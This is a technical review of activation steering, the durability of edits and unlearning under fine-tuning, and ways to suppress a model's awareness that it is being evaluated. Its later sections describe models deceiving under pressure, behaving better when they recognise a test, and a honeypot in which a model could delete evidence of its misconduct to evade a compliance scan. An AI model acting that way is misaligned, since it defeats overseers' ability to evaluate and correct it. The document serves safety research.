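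The argument can fail in a model for several reasons. If the behaviour needs both A and B, switching on only one does nothing. Another component may respond to the added signal by cancelling part of it. An engineer may dilute the signal by averaging it with vectors for other behaviours. In a long answer, the model may correct text it wrote under the edit's influence.

A fair test would add and remove the same behaviour at the same sites and measure both effects on one scale. Nobody seems to have done this. Jain and colleagues induced approval-seeking by adding a few directions but barely reduced it by removing more directions, although they scored the two edits differently.

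The evidence that adding a behaviour can fail is clearer. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) steered two 8-billion-parameter models towards the yes/no answers that matched a trait, such as conscientiousness. In 206 test cases, the unedited model strongly favoured the other answer. Steering failed to change that answer in 155 of them, whichever layers the researchers chose, even when they tried every possible set of three. They used preset steering strengths, so stronger steering might have changed some of these answers.

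### Whether steering more layers helps

*First-Order Steering* compared steering at one layer with steering at every layer. The method trains an adapter, a small change to the weights, for each behaviour. It then calculates how a layer's activations would begin to shift as the adapter is switched on, and uses the average shift over many prompts as the steering vector. The behaviours were answering through elaborate analogies, writing everything in bullet points, and using ornate, archaic language. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed each behaviour when the researchers steered towards it, alone or together with other behaviours.

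| Model | Layers steered | Analogies | Bullet points | Ornate language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | One | 42.2 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 64.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | All | 66.0 | 89.8 | 87.8 | 81.2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | One | 0.5 | 60.1 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | All | 0.3 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B | One | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| Mistral 7B | All | 0.3 | 64.7 | 41.2 | 35.4 |

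Steering every layer helped all three behaviours in Qwen. In Mistral it almost eliminated the analogies, which accounts for most of the fall in the average. The all-layer vectors also came from different adapters, trained in every layer, and adding a vector at each layer probably raised the total dose. Mistral's result could therefore come from worse vectors or too high a dose.

*First-Order Steering* also measured how evenly the steering was spread:

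effective number of layers = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here *p₁* is the first layer's share of the total squared length of the vectors. If ten layers have equal shares, the result is 10. The averages were 7.4 for Qwen, 11.1 for Mistral and 20.3 for Gemma. Qwen had the most concentrated steering and gained the most, but Mistral got worse while Gemma didn't, so this number alone doesn't predict whether more layers will help.

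The gains are more consistent when an engineer trains the vectors for all layers together. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) prompted models to show a trait, recorded how the prompt changed their activations, and trained vectors to reproduce the change without the prompt. Some of their edits used the same dose at every token, while others calculated each token's dose from its activation. To compare the methods fairly, they adjusted each method's overall dose until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The scores below are out of 100 and average three traits: sycophancy, hallucination and evil.

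| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, difference between average activations | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, trained vector, constant dose | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, trained vector, dose varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, trained vectors, constant dose | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, trained vectors, dose varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
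| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering one layer produced a good deal of each trait, but steering every layer had a much stronger effect for the same loss of coherence. Varying the steering strength by token helped considerably with one layer but made little difference with all of them.

Prompting changes activations strongly at some tokens, such as those that end a sentence, and hardly at all at others, whereas a constant vector is added equally at every token. When Heyman and Vandeputte added one, it made the activations at that layer less like the prompted ones. In later layers the activations became more like the prompted ones, which suggests that the rest of the network partly reshaped the added signal. Later layers can therefore make an added signal more effective, as well as counteract it.

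On some tasks, steering with a constant vector at one layer doesn't work. In one test, Phi-3 mini wasn't shown the formatting instructions that its answers were checked against. Its answers followed them 11.9% of the time without steering and 11.6% with such a vector. Varying the vector's strength by token raised this to 62.8%, and using constant vectors at all layers raised it to 61.9%.

A vector trained for one layer may be a poor choice for the same layer in an all-layer edit. On its own, it has to supply the whole change that a prompt would have built up by that point, while in an all-layer edit it only has to supply what that layer would add. Suppose a prompt shifts the residual stream by (10, 0) in the earlier layers, and the next layer adds (0, 1). A one-layer edit there needs the vector (10, 1), but an all-layer edit needs only (0, 1). These vectors are about 84 degrees apart, even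 though both edits produce the same final activation. Joint training may divide the change between layers differently, but an engineer shouldn't expect the two kinds of vector to be interchangeable.

### Why the best layer depends on the input

The best layer to steer for one prompt may be a poor choice for another. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, suggest that this is because a behaviour can involve different concepts in different contexts, and the model may represent those concepts at different layers. For example, a positive film review might depend on concepts such as acting, and a positive restaurant review on concepts such as flavour. They also built a tiny model with four possible inputs, two of which are best steered at the first layer and two at the second.

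They then tested Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, measuring how much the logit difference rose with the dose. Picking the best layer for each question with hindsight improved the average result over the best fixed layer by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. Some improvement was guaranteed, because the best of 32 or 40 layers can't do worse than a fixed one.

Predicting the right layer in advance is the more useful test. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to do this from an embedding of the prompt, a vector that summarises its meaning. On new questions, the predicted layers beat the fixed layer by about 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen. The share of questions that moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama, but only from 83% to 85% in Qwen.

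Nelwan and Wicaksono extended this to several layers per question. For each question, they tried all 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32. Choosing the three layers with the largest individual effects worked almost as well, losing an average of at most about 2.6 percentage points on any trait.

The shortcut works because neighbouring layers are close substitutes. The vectors in the useful middle layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama 3 8B and 0.61 in Aya Expanse 8B, so replacing one layer with its neighbour changed little. Many questions also needed fewer than three layers. For a third of the questions with room for improvement in Llama, and 61% in Aya, the best set included a very early layer that did almost nothing.

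Both the full search and the shortcut need to know the target answer to each question, which an engineer won't have in deployment. Nelwan and Wicaksono therefore built a version that works without it:

1. One small network ranks the layers using an embedding of the prompt.
2. A classifier predicts which answer the steering should favour.
3. The system steers the top-ranked layer and measures the probability of that answer.
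4. It adds the next layer and measures again, up to a maximum of five layers, or three if the unedited model gives the predicted answer a probability below 50%.
5. It stops early if the probability stops rising, or if "yes" and "no" together become too unlikely, which suggests that the output is breaking down. It then uses the best set so far.

With three layers for every question, the ranking achieved 93% of the full search's improvement in Llama and 65% in Aya. The stopping rule used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya, and kept nearly all of that improvement. In Llama, it also reduced the average rise in perplexity from 9.4 to 5.6.

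Steering extra layers without a stopping rule can do serious damage. One comparison method steered the same layers for every question, choosing those with a high average effect. With one layer, it turned 12 matching answers into non-matching ones across 2,400 tests. With five, it did this to 249 answers and corrected only 228. For one trait in Llama, severe jumps in perplexity across all the methods rose from 30 with three layers to 624 with five, but such jumps were rare elsewhere.

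Some of the variation between questions probably comes from a label preference like the one Tan and colleagues found in steering vectors. In Llama, the fixed set helped when the target answer was "yes" and often did harm when it was "no". Choosing layers separately for each question can work around this preference without removing it, so an engineer should check for it before building a layer selector.

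### Adding several behaviours at once

The simplest way to add several behaviours is to average their vectors, but this dilutes each one. If four vectors are perpendicular, their average contains a quarter of each. When the effect of a vector follows an S-curve as its strength increases, a quarter may be too little to have much effect, even if the vectors don't interfere with each other.

In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) compared averaging with two methods that keep the vectors separate. One gives each trait its own fixed layer. The other, SYNC, chooses each trait's layer anew at every token, based on where recent activations have moved most towards that trait's vector compared with the others. The researchers steered groups of three or four unwanted traits together, at negative and positive doses. The table gives some of the results as the change in a judge's score per unit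 of dose.

| Trait and model | Averaged vector | Separate fixed layers | SYNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.216 | 0.365 |
| Hallucination, Mistral 7B | 0.206 | 0.407 | 0.633 |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.034 | 0.222 | 0.158 |
| Sycophancy, Mistral 7B | 0.154 | 0.299 | −0.014 |

SYNC had the largest effect in 21 of 28 comparisons, and its lead over both other methods was statistically significant in 15. But on sycophancy it did worse than fixed layers in both models and had almost no effect in Mistral.

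SYNC's success may come mainly from steering the prompt rather than from choosing a layer for each token. It steers the prompt by adding the averaged vector at every layer before the model starts to answer. When Wicaksana and colleagues tested the parts separately, this step accounted for most of the gain. Replacing fixed layers with changing ones produced a significant further gain in the target traits in only one of four tests. An engineer could therefore try separate fixed layers and prompt steering first, since they are simpler.

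In the experiments with analogies, bullet points and ornate language, changing the weights was a more reliable way to combine behaviours than steering. Merging the adapters produced the intended behaviours 79.9% of the time on average, compared with 46.4% for the best one-layer steering method. That method included a correction for each combination of behaviours, similar to the interaction terms in Erramilli's formula. The correction raised the average from 55.4% to 64.7% in Qwen but by less than two points in the other models. All these averages mix tests of one, two and three behaviours, so they don't show how much each extra behaviour weakens the others.

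### When the model recovers from steering

Steering can also lose its effect partway through an answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* describes how Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the user's question while the steering was still on. The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance.

They asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered each answer towards an unrelated subject. The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They set the steering strength for each feature so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for answering the question. A judge model then split each answer wherever the steered model explicitly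 started again, and scored each attempt.

In one example, Llama was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature that represented body positions. It began by explaining how to calculate probability while standing or sitting, which scored 0. It then admitted a mistake and gave a mostly relevant answer, which scored 75. The second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so the steering was still affecting the model somewhat.

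Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% the final attempt scored higher than the first. Each of the four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, improved in this way in less than 1% of steered answers. No model restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. Size may not explain the difference, because the models also differed in architecture and training. The measure excludes any recovery that a model doesn't announce.

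The result didn't depend on the autoencoder. Steering vectors made from the activations for random Wikipedia article titles gave a success rate of 3.6%. Restarts were most common just below the steering strength the researchers normally used, while much higher strengths made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

#### Whether the model detects the steering

The model might restart because it detects a disturbance in its activations or because it notices the strange text it has written. To find out which, the researchers copied the beginnings of off-topic answers into Llama's reply and let it continue without steering. It restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% when they steered it on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Off-topic text in its reply is therefore enough to make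 the model restart, and steering makes both the restart and the recovery less likely.

A second test examined whether relevant text already in the answer was enough to keep the model on topic after a restart. The researchers gave the steered model a relevant opening of the same length as its own corrected text, and scored only what followed. The average score was 30.4, compared with 8.7 without an opening and 54.5 for the model's natural text after a restart. A relevant opening therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

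The other half could come from internal resistance to the steering, but there are simpler explanations. The model's own correction may give it better context than a generic opening does. The researchers also selected episodes in which the restart had already improved the answer, which biases the comparison in favour of the natural text.

#### Removing the features linked to restarts

The researchers also looked for features that might cause the restarts, and found 26 whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a fall of about 25%. Doing the same to random features with similar activity did not reduce restarts (the rate was 7.9%), so the effect appears to be specific to the chosen features.

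Three quarters of the restarts survived, so the 26 features are at most part of the mechanism. They also don't look like a simple detector of irrelevant text, because about half of them were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 lowered the success rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only about three answers out of about 240 in each condition.

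#### What this means for useful edits

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* notes that all these tests used harmless steering towards irrelevant subjects. They also excluded more abstract features, because models often fail to detect that kind of steering as abnormal. Sycophancy and honesty are abstract, and a sycophantic answer can stay on topic. A model might therefore recover less often from steering on these traits, but nobody has shown this.

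Instructions can make recovery much more common. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. A system prompt that asks a model to check its work might similarly weaken a useful edit. An engineer can check for this by scoring the beginning and end of long answers separately, because an average could hide a late recovery.

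### How this differs from drug tolerance

Patients can also become less responsive to an activating drug, which doctors call tolerance. With regular use of an opioid, for example, the receptors it acts on respond less strongly, cells may move some of those receptors away from their surface, and the signalling inside the cells adapts. These changes outlast each dose, so the same dose later relieves less pain, and a patient who stops suddenly can have withdrawal symptoms.

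Llama's recovery involves no lasting change of this kind, because its weights are fixed. But within an answer, the model keeps the text so far and the stored activations for it, and the text alone can trigger a restart.

A reflex is a closer comparison than tolerance. If a drug raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, sensors in the arteries detect the rise and the heart slows down. This happens while the drug is still acting, even on the first dose. A model would develop something more like tolerance only if its weights changed, for example through training with the steering on.

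## Keeping a behaviour removed after further training

Further training can undo an edit by changing the model's weights, whereas self-repair and Llama's mid-answer recovery from steering happen while the weights stay fixed. Companies routinely fine-tune finished models, which means training them a little more on a smaller dataset, and anyone can do this to a model whose weights are public. Of these failures, only those caused by further training resemble drug resistance, in which the treated population changes and stays changed after the drug wears off.

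### Why doctors give drugs together

Resistance often exists before treatment starts. Microbes and cancer cells make copying errors as they multiply, so a large population usually contains a few members that a given drug can't kill. The drug kills their competitors, and the survivors multiply and replace them.

Doctors saw this in the 1940s with streptomycin, the first effective antibiotic for tuberculosis. Many patients improved for a few months and then relapsed with bacteria that streptomycin no longer killed. British trials found that adding a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid, made streptomycin resistance much less common.

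Suppose one cell in 100 million resists drug A, one in 100 million resists drug B, and the two kinds of resistance are independent. Among a billion cells, about ten will resist A and about ten will resist B, but the chance that even one resists both is about one in 10 million. If a single mutation defeats both drugs and occurs in one cell in a billion, however, the expected number of cells that resist both is one, which can be enough for a relapse.

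Treating HIV takes several drugs at once because the virus mutates so fast. Suppose the virus makes 10 billion copies a day, and each resistance mutation occurs in one copy in 100,000. About 100,000 new copies a day would resist one drug and about one would resist two, but a copy that resists three would appear only once in 100,000 days. Single drugs stopped working as resistance developed, but the three-drug combinations doctors adopted in 1996 can suppress the virus for decades. They don't cure the infection, because some infected cells lie dormant, and the virus usually returns within weeks if a patient stops treatment.

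Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, made a more realistic calculation for tumours. They estimated growth and shrinkage rates from 68 tumours in 20 melanoma patients who took vemurafenib, the BRAF inhibitor. In their model, the expected number of cells that resist both drugs at the start of treatment is roughly:

M × n₁ × n₂ × μ² if no single mutation defeats both drugs

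M × n₁₂ × μ if at least one does

Here *M* is the number of cells, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of mutations that cause resistance to only the first drug and only the second, and *n₁₂* is the number that cause resistance to both. The factor μ combines the mutation rate with the tumour's history of cell division and death. For a tumour of a billion cells, their values make μ about 0.00000025. With 50 mutations for each drug, the formulas give about 13,000 cells that resist one drug and 0.16 that resist both. Adding one mutation that causes resistance to both drugs raises the number of doubly resistant cells from 0.16 to about 250.

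They also simulated giving the drugs together or in sequence to a tumour of this size.

| Mutations that defeat both drugs | Tumours eradicated, drugs together | Tumours eradicated, one drug after the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0% |
| One | 26% | 0% |

Sequential treatment fails because the cells that resist the first drug keep multiplying while the patient takes it. By the time the doctor switches drugs, there are so many of these cells that some also resist the second. If a single mutation can make a cell resistant to both drugs, even simultaneous treatment usually fails, although in about a quarter of cases no such cell arises and survives.

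Simultaneous treatment doesn't always work better. *Biomarkers or biotargets?* describes a simulation in which chemotherapy favours cells with high levels of a marker that a second drug targets. Giving the second drug after chemotherapy nearly eliminated the tumour, because resistance to chemotherapy had made the cells more vulnerable to the second drug. But *A novel combination therapy for ER+ breast cancer suppresses drug resistance* modelled chemotherapy and disulfiram, and found that combining them worked better than alternating them every week or two.

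### Where gradient descent differs from selection

Fine-tuning usually applies gradient descent to a single model, not selection to a population of variants. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on the training data, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. HIV mutates at random with respect to the drugs, so it needs two rare mutations to resist two unrelated drugs, whereas gradient descent can rebuild two routes to a behaviour in the same step. Three HIV drugs are so effective together because the small probabilities of resistance to each are multiplied, and this reasoning doesn't apply to edits at three sites.

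A removed behaviour comes back if the new training data reward it, or reward something that depends on the same weights. The edit itself doesn't favour the behaviour's return, unlike a drug, which gives resistant cells an advantage by killing the others.

A model can still have something like pre-existing resistance, because an edit may leave most of a route intact. Consider a route with two weights in a row, *u* and *v*, which produces a behaviour of strength *uv*. Both weights start at 1. After an edit, the model trains on data that reward a strength of 1, and each step changes the weights like this:

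u → u + 0.1 × (1 − uv) × v

v → v + 0.1 × (1 − uv) × u

The change in *u* is proportional to *v*, so a weight recovers quickly if its partner is intact. If an engineer cuts *u* to 0.01 and leaves *v* alone, the behaviour returns to half strength after 6 steps. Cutting both to 0.01 increases this to 48 steps.

Cutting the same weight in several parallel routes has no such benefit. If two of these routes feed the behaviour and the engineer cuts only *u* in each, training repairs both together, and the behaviour reaches half strength in 3 steps instead of 6. Editing every parallel route may be necessary to remove a behaviour from a model that won't be trained further, but it doesn't keep the behaviour from returning if training resumes.

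*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference in networks trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning suppressed some of the grammar's rules, and the researchers then retrained the network on the full grammar. The network relearned most of the suppressed rules much faster than a new network learned them from scratch, but this advantage disappeared when the fine-tuning had lasted much longer. A model can therefore stop showing a behaviour long before it loses the ability to relearn it quickly.

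A trait can also persist outside the weights, in the optimiser state. In many training programs, this state includes running averages of past gradients, which are used in later updates. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) reports that the optimiser state can carry the influence of earlier training data with no visible effect on the model, and that later training on other data can make that influence appear. Resetting the optimiser state removes this risk. The grammar researchers did reset it, so the fast relearning they observed must have come from the weights.

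These results suggest that an engineer can measure durability by training the edited model on data that reward the old behaviour and counting the steps until it returns. That count can be compared with the number of steps a similar model needs to learn the behaviour for the first time. A second test is to train the edited model on ordinary data unrelated to the behaviour and check whether it returns, since most fine-tuning isn't meant to bring it back.

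### Edits written into the weights

An engineer can write some steering edits permanently into the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this to make five models answer more briefly. They found a direction *d* for brevity and strengthened whatever each layer already wrote along it:

W′ = W + a × d dᵀ W

Here *W* is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, and *a* sets the strength at each layer. They then fine-tuned each edited model in two ways, using 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning on example answers and about 420 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

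| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

Reinforcement learning preserved the edit in every model. After this training, edited models averaged 59.4 tokens per answer and unedited models averaged 95.9, so the training alone doesn't explain the shorter answers. Supervised fine-tuning preserved an average of 73% of the effect, but the three Llama models kept all of it, Qwen kept 29%, and SOLAR kept none. The two kinds of training used different data, so the results don't show that one is generally safer.

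Fine-tuning barely changed the edit itself, even where the behaviour returned. Across the two behaviours that Glass and colleagues edited, it restored an average of only 0.4% of what the edit had changed along the steering direction. Training had mostly bypassed the edit rather than undoing it, so an engineer who checked only the weights would have concluded that SOLAR's edit was intact. For refusal, the other behaviour they edited, supervised fine-tuning reversed more of the effect, probably because the training data included some refusals.

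Edits to individual facts are fragile as well. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning all the weights destroyed many more edits than training a small adapter did. With several editing methods, fine-tuning also removed a larger share of the edits when more had been made. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), editing reduced a model's retention of its original knowledge from 100% to about 80%, but later fine-tuning barely changed this figure. The edited facts were generally less stable, so they seem to have weaker support than facts learned in the original training.

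### Training the behaviour away

An engineer can train the model to stop a behaviour instead of calculating an edit. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this on a form of sycophancy in which a hint such as "I believe the answer is B" changes a model's answer. They compared four methods that train a model to answer the same way with and without the hint.

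All four made the models follow hints less often, but the models still used the circuit that carries the hint to the answer. Resetting that circuit's attention heads to their values on the prompt without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads. An intact circuit like this could allow the behaviour to return quickly.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model for 125 steps on harmless instructions. The Gemma 2 2B models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement, but the original model also followed hints more often after the same fine-tuning. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, none of the four Gemma results differed clearly from zero. The largest remaining loss in Llama 3.1 8B was 16%, which was also not clearly different from zero. Any durability test needs this control, because fine-tuning can create a behaviour as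 well as restore one that was removed.

A more obvious weakness than relapse was that every training hint came before the question. When a hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the hint-following. Correct hints also lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to ignore hints rather than check whether they were correct.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, found a much less durable change. They studied two 32-billion-parameter models that could answer questions correctly but often gave false answers under pressure, such as an instruction to please the user. Training the models on their own honest answers, with a note in the reasoning that acknowledged the pressure, cut deception from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%. Ten steps of training on deceptive examples could restore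 most of the deception.

Those ten steps of retraining were far better at restoring old deception than at causing it on questions where the original model had been honest. This suggests that the models had retained the link between pressure and deception. Tang and Khanna also tried simulating the retraining and teaching the model to stay honest after it. This method withstood the ten-step test, but it took ten times as much compute per step and made the model worse at using legitimate instructions in its context.

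In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on new tests and larger models, but Chen et al. didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Unlearning and latent adversarial training

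Unlearning is training that tries to make a model lose specific knowledge or an ability. Researchers have tested whether it lasts more than they have for most edits, often using questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and the results are mostly poor. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), nearly all of the model's performance on such questions returned within 200 steps of further training. The paper's own method held up best against training on general text but remained vulnerable to training on related documents.

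Further training can bring back unlearned information even when the new data don't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that this could happen with harmless examples whose sentences were structured like the unlearned text, even if they were about different people or things. Examples about the same subjects in a different format did not have this effect. Testing an edit only against data on the same topic could therefore miss a likely cause of relapse.

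*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why unlearned knowledge can return. It treats the model's output as a mixture of two distributions, one that expresses the knowledge and one that doesn't. Unlearning can shift the mixture towards the second while leaving the first intact, and harmless training can then shift it back. The theory covers knowledge from fine-tuning but not from a model's original training, so it can't explain every case.

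Latent adversarial training targets the remaining routes directly. During training, an optimiser searches for small changes to the model's activations that bring back the unwanted output, and the model learns to avoid that output even when those changes are applied. In principle, this could weaken backup routes that no ordinary prompt activates.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports a modest benefit from latent adversarial training. The original model answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. After unlearning and brief retraining, it scored 50% without latent adversarial training and 43% with it. With a cruder unlearning method, it scored 63% without and 55% with. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the first comparison is especially uncertain.

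In a later and larger test, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025, *Deep Ignorance*) got less encouraging results with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that unwanted text no longer produces its usual activations. Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, with or without added latent adversarial training.

### Distilling an edited model into a fresh one

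If the problem is what remains in the old weights, an engineer can use distillation to train a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of the old one, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a student inherits abilities that its teacher has but doesn't show.

The researchers began with an ideal case. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until their outputs almost matched, and did the same with a randomly initialized student. Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the student learned it about as fast as the English-only model. The same happened when they removed multiplication and division from models trained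 on arithmetic.

This is strong evidence that matching outputs isn't enough, because the two students behaved almost identically before the final training. It also separates the effect of the weights from that of the teacher, which was the same for both.

In practice, no perfect teacher exists, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models. Their fresh students still relearned much more slowly than the teachers did, although a teacher that had unlearned badly produced a weaker student. To save compute, they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights instead of starting from nothing:

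damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

At α = 0 the weights are unchanged. Higher values destroy more of them, which makes relearning slower but requires more distillation to repair the student. At its strongest setting, the method was about as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much compute.

That still takes a lot of compute for a large model. When the researchers applied a weaker version to Gemma 2 2B, a general knowledge score fell by an average of 4.9 points, possibly because they used too little data to repair the damage. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one could apply unlearning first with little extra compute.

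Distillation has also produced durable unlearning in a model that handles images. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that accuracy on forgotten images rose only from 29.3% to 30.6% after relearning with 20% of the forgotten data, although relearning with more data restored more of the accuracy.

### Preventing the model from learning it

The most durable approach is to prevent the model from learning the behaviour in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents about hazardous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related text, and fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and didn't measurably harm other abilities.

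Filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods addressed different weaknesses. However, no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

Filtering depends on finding the documents to remove, and it always misses some. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead confined knowledge of a topic to part of the network. They reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology and trained a small model on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights, and the model trained on clearly unrelated articles with those weights switched off. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero and measured how much biology text each model needed to regain an ordinary model's performance.

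| Method | Biology text needed, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 |
| Confining biology to reserved weights | 92 |

Confining the topic to reserved weights was about as durable as strict filtering, and it let the model keep more knowledge of related subjects. It slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved weights too, which suggests that the method tolerates some labelling mistakes.

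None of this transfers easily to sycophancy. A filter can remove articles on a topic, but a model can learn to agree with people from almost any conversation. The facts and social understanding it uses to do this are also what it needs to answer honestly. Filtering the examples used in later training is more realistic, though it may not remove what the model learned earlier.

Another preventive method is to steer the model during fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how engineers can do this with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. The engineer steers the model towards the unwanted trait during training. Suppose training on the data would otherwise shift the model's activations by 3 along the sycophancy direction. If a steering vector already supplies that shift, the weights don't have to change to produce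 it. The engineer switches the vector off after training, and ideally the model is no more sycophantic than it was before.

This protects the model from one round of fine-tuning. There is little reason to expect the protection to last through another round without the vector, since the weights could then change as usual. The method can also have side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) audited its safety in three models because earlier work had recommended it for preserving general ability without checking this.

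### Joint and sequential edits

None of the studies described here tested whether two edits made together last longer than the same edits made one after the other. For edits to separate weights, the timing can matter only if the model is trained further between the first edit and the second. Without that training, the final weights are identical.

The earlier route with weights *u* and *v* suggests that joint edits could last longer than edits made one after another. Suppose the engineer cuts *u* to 0.01, training brings the behaviour back to half strength, and the engineer then cuts *v* to 0.01. By that point *u* has recovered to about 0.48, so the behaviour returns to half strength after another 14 steps, compared with 48 when both weights are cut at the start. Waiting to make the second edit gives *u* time to recover, similar to how the system recovers from the first treatment before the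 second begins in Bozic and colleagues' simulations. But this is a toy model with two weights in series, and real networks have many other routes.

An engineer could run a fairly simple test with two copies of a model. The first copy would receive two edits and then be fine-tuned. The second would receive the first edit, half of the same fine-tuning, the second edit and then the other half. The engineer would then train both copies on data that reward the old behaviour and count the steps until it returned. An unedited copy with the same fine-tuning would show how much of the behaviour came from the fine-tuning data.

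Until someone runs such a test, it is safest to assume that an edit needs checking after every round of training. A developer who controls the weights can also repeat the edit. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* reports that applying its unlearning update again after fine-tuning recovered some of the lost effect with little downside.

Repeating an edit won't always work. If an engineer removed a direction from the weights and further training then restored the behaviour through a different route, the direction is still missing, so removing it again changes almost nothing. The engineer has to find the new route before making another edit.

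## Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Safety evaluators want to know how a model will behave in use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Its effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test on a single task that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

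Evaluators can use an activation edit to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, then repeat the test. If the model now misbehaves, its earlier good score may have depended on recognising the test. If it still behaves well, either its behaviour doesn't depend on that recognition or the edit missed some of the routes that carry it. A partial edit is more dangerous here than for sycophancy because it can make an unsafe model look safe.

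### Anthropic's edits to Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such a test on a model released in September 2025. The main dataset had 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. In one, the model works as a company's assistant and learns that a compliance scan may uncover its misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log. The unedited model took no misaligned action on any of the 100 prompts, but it described the situation as a test more than 80% of the time.

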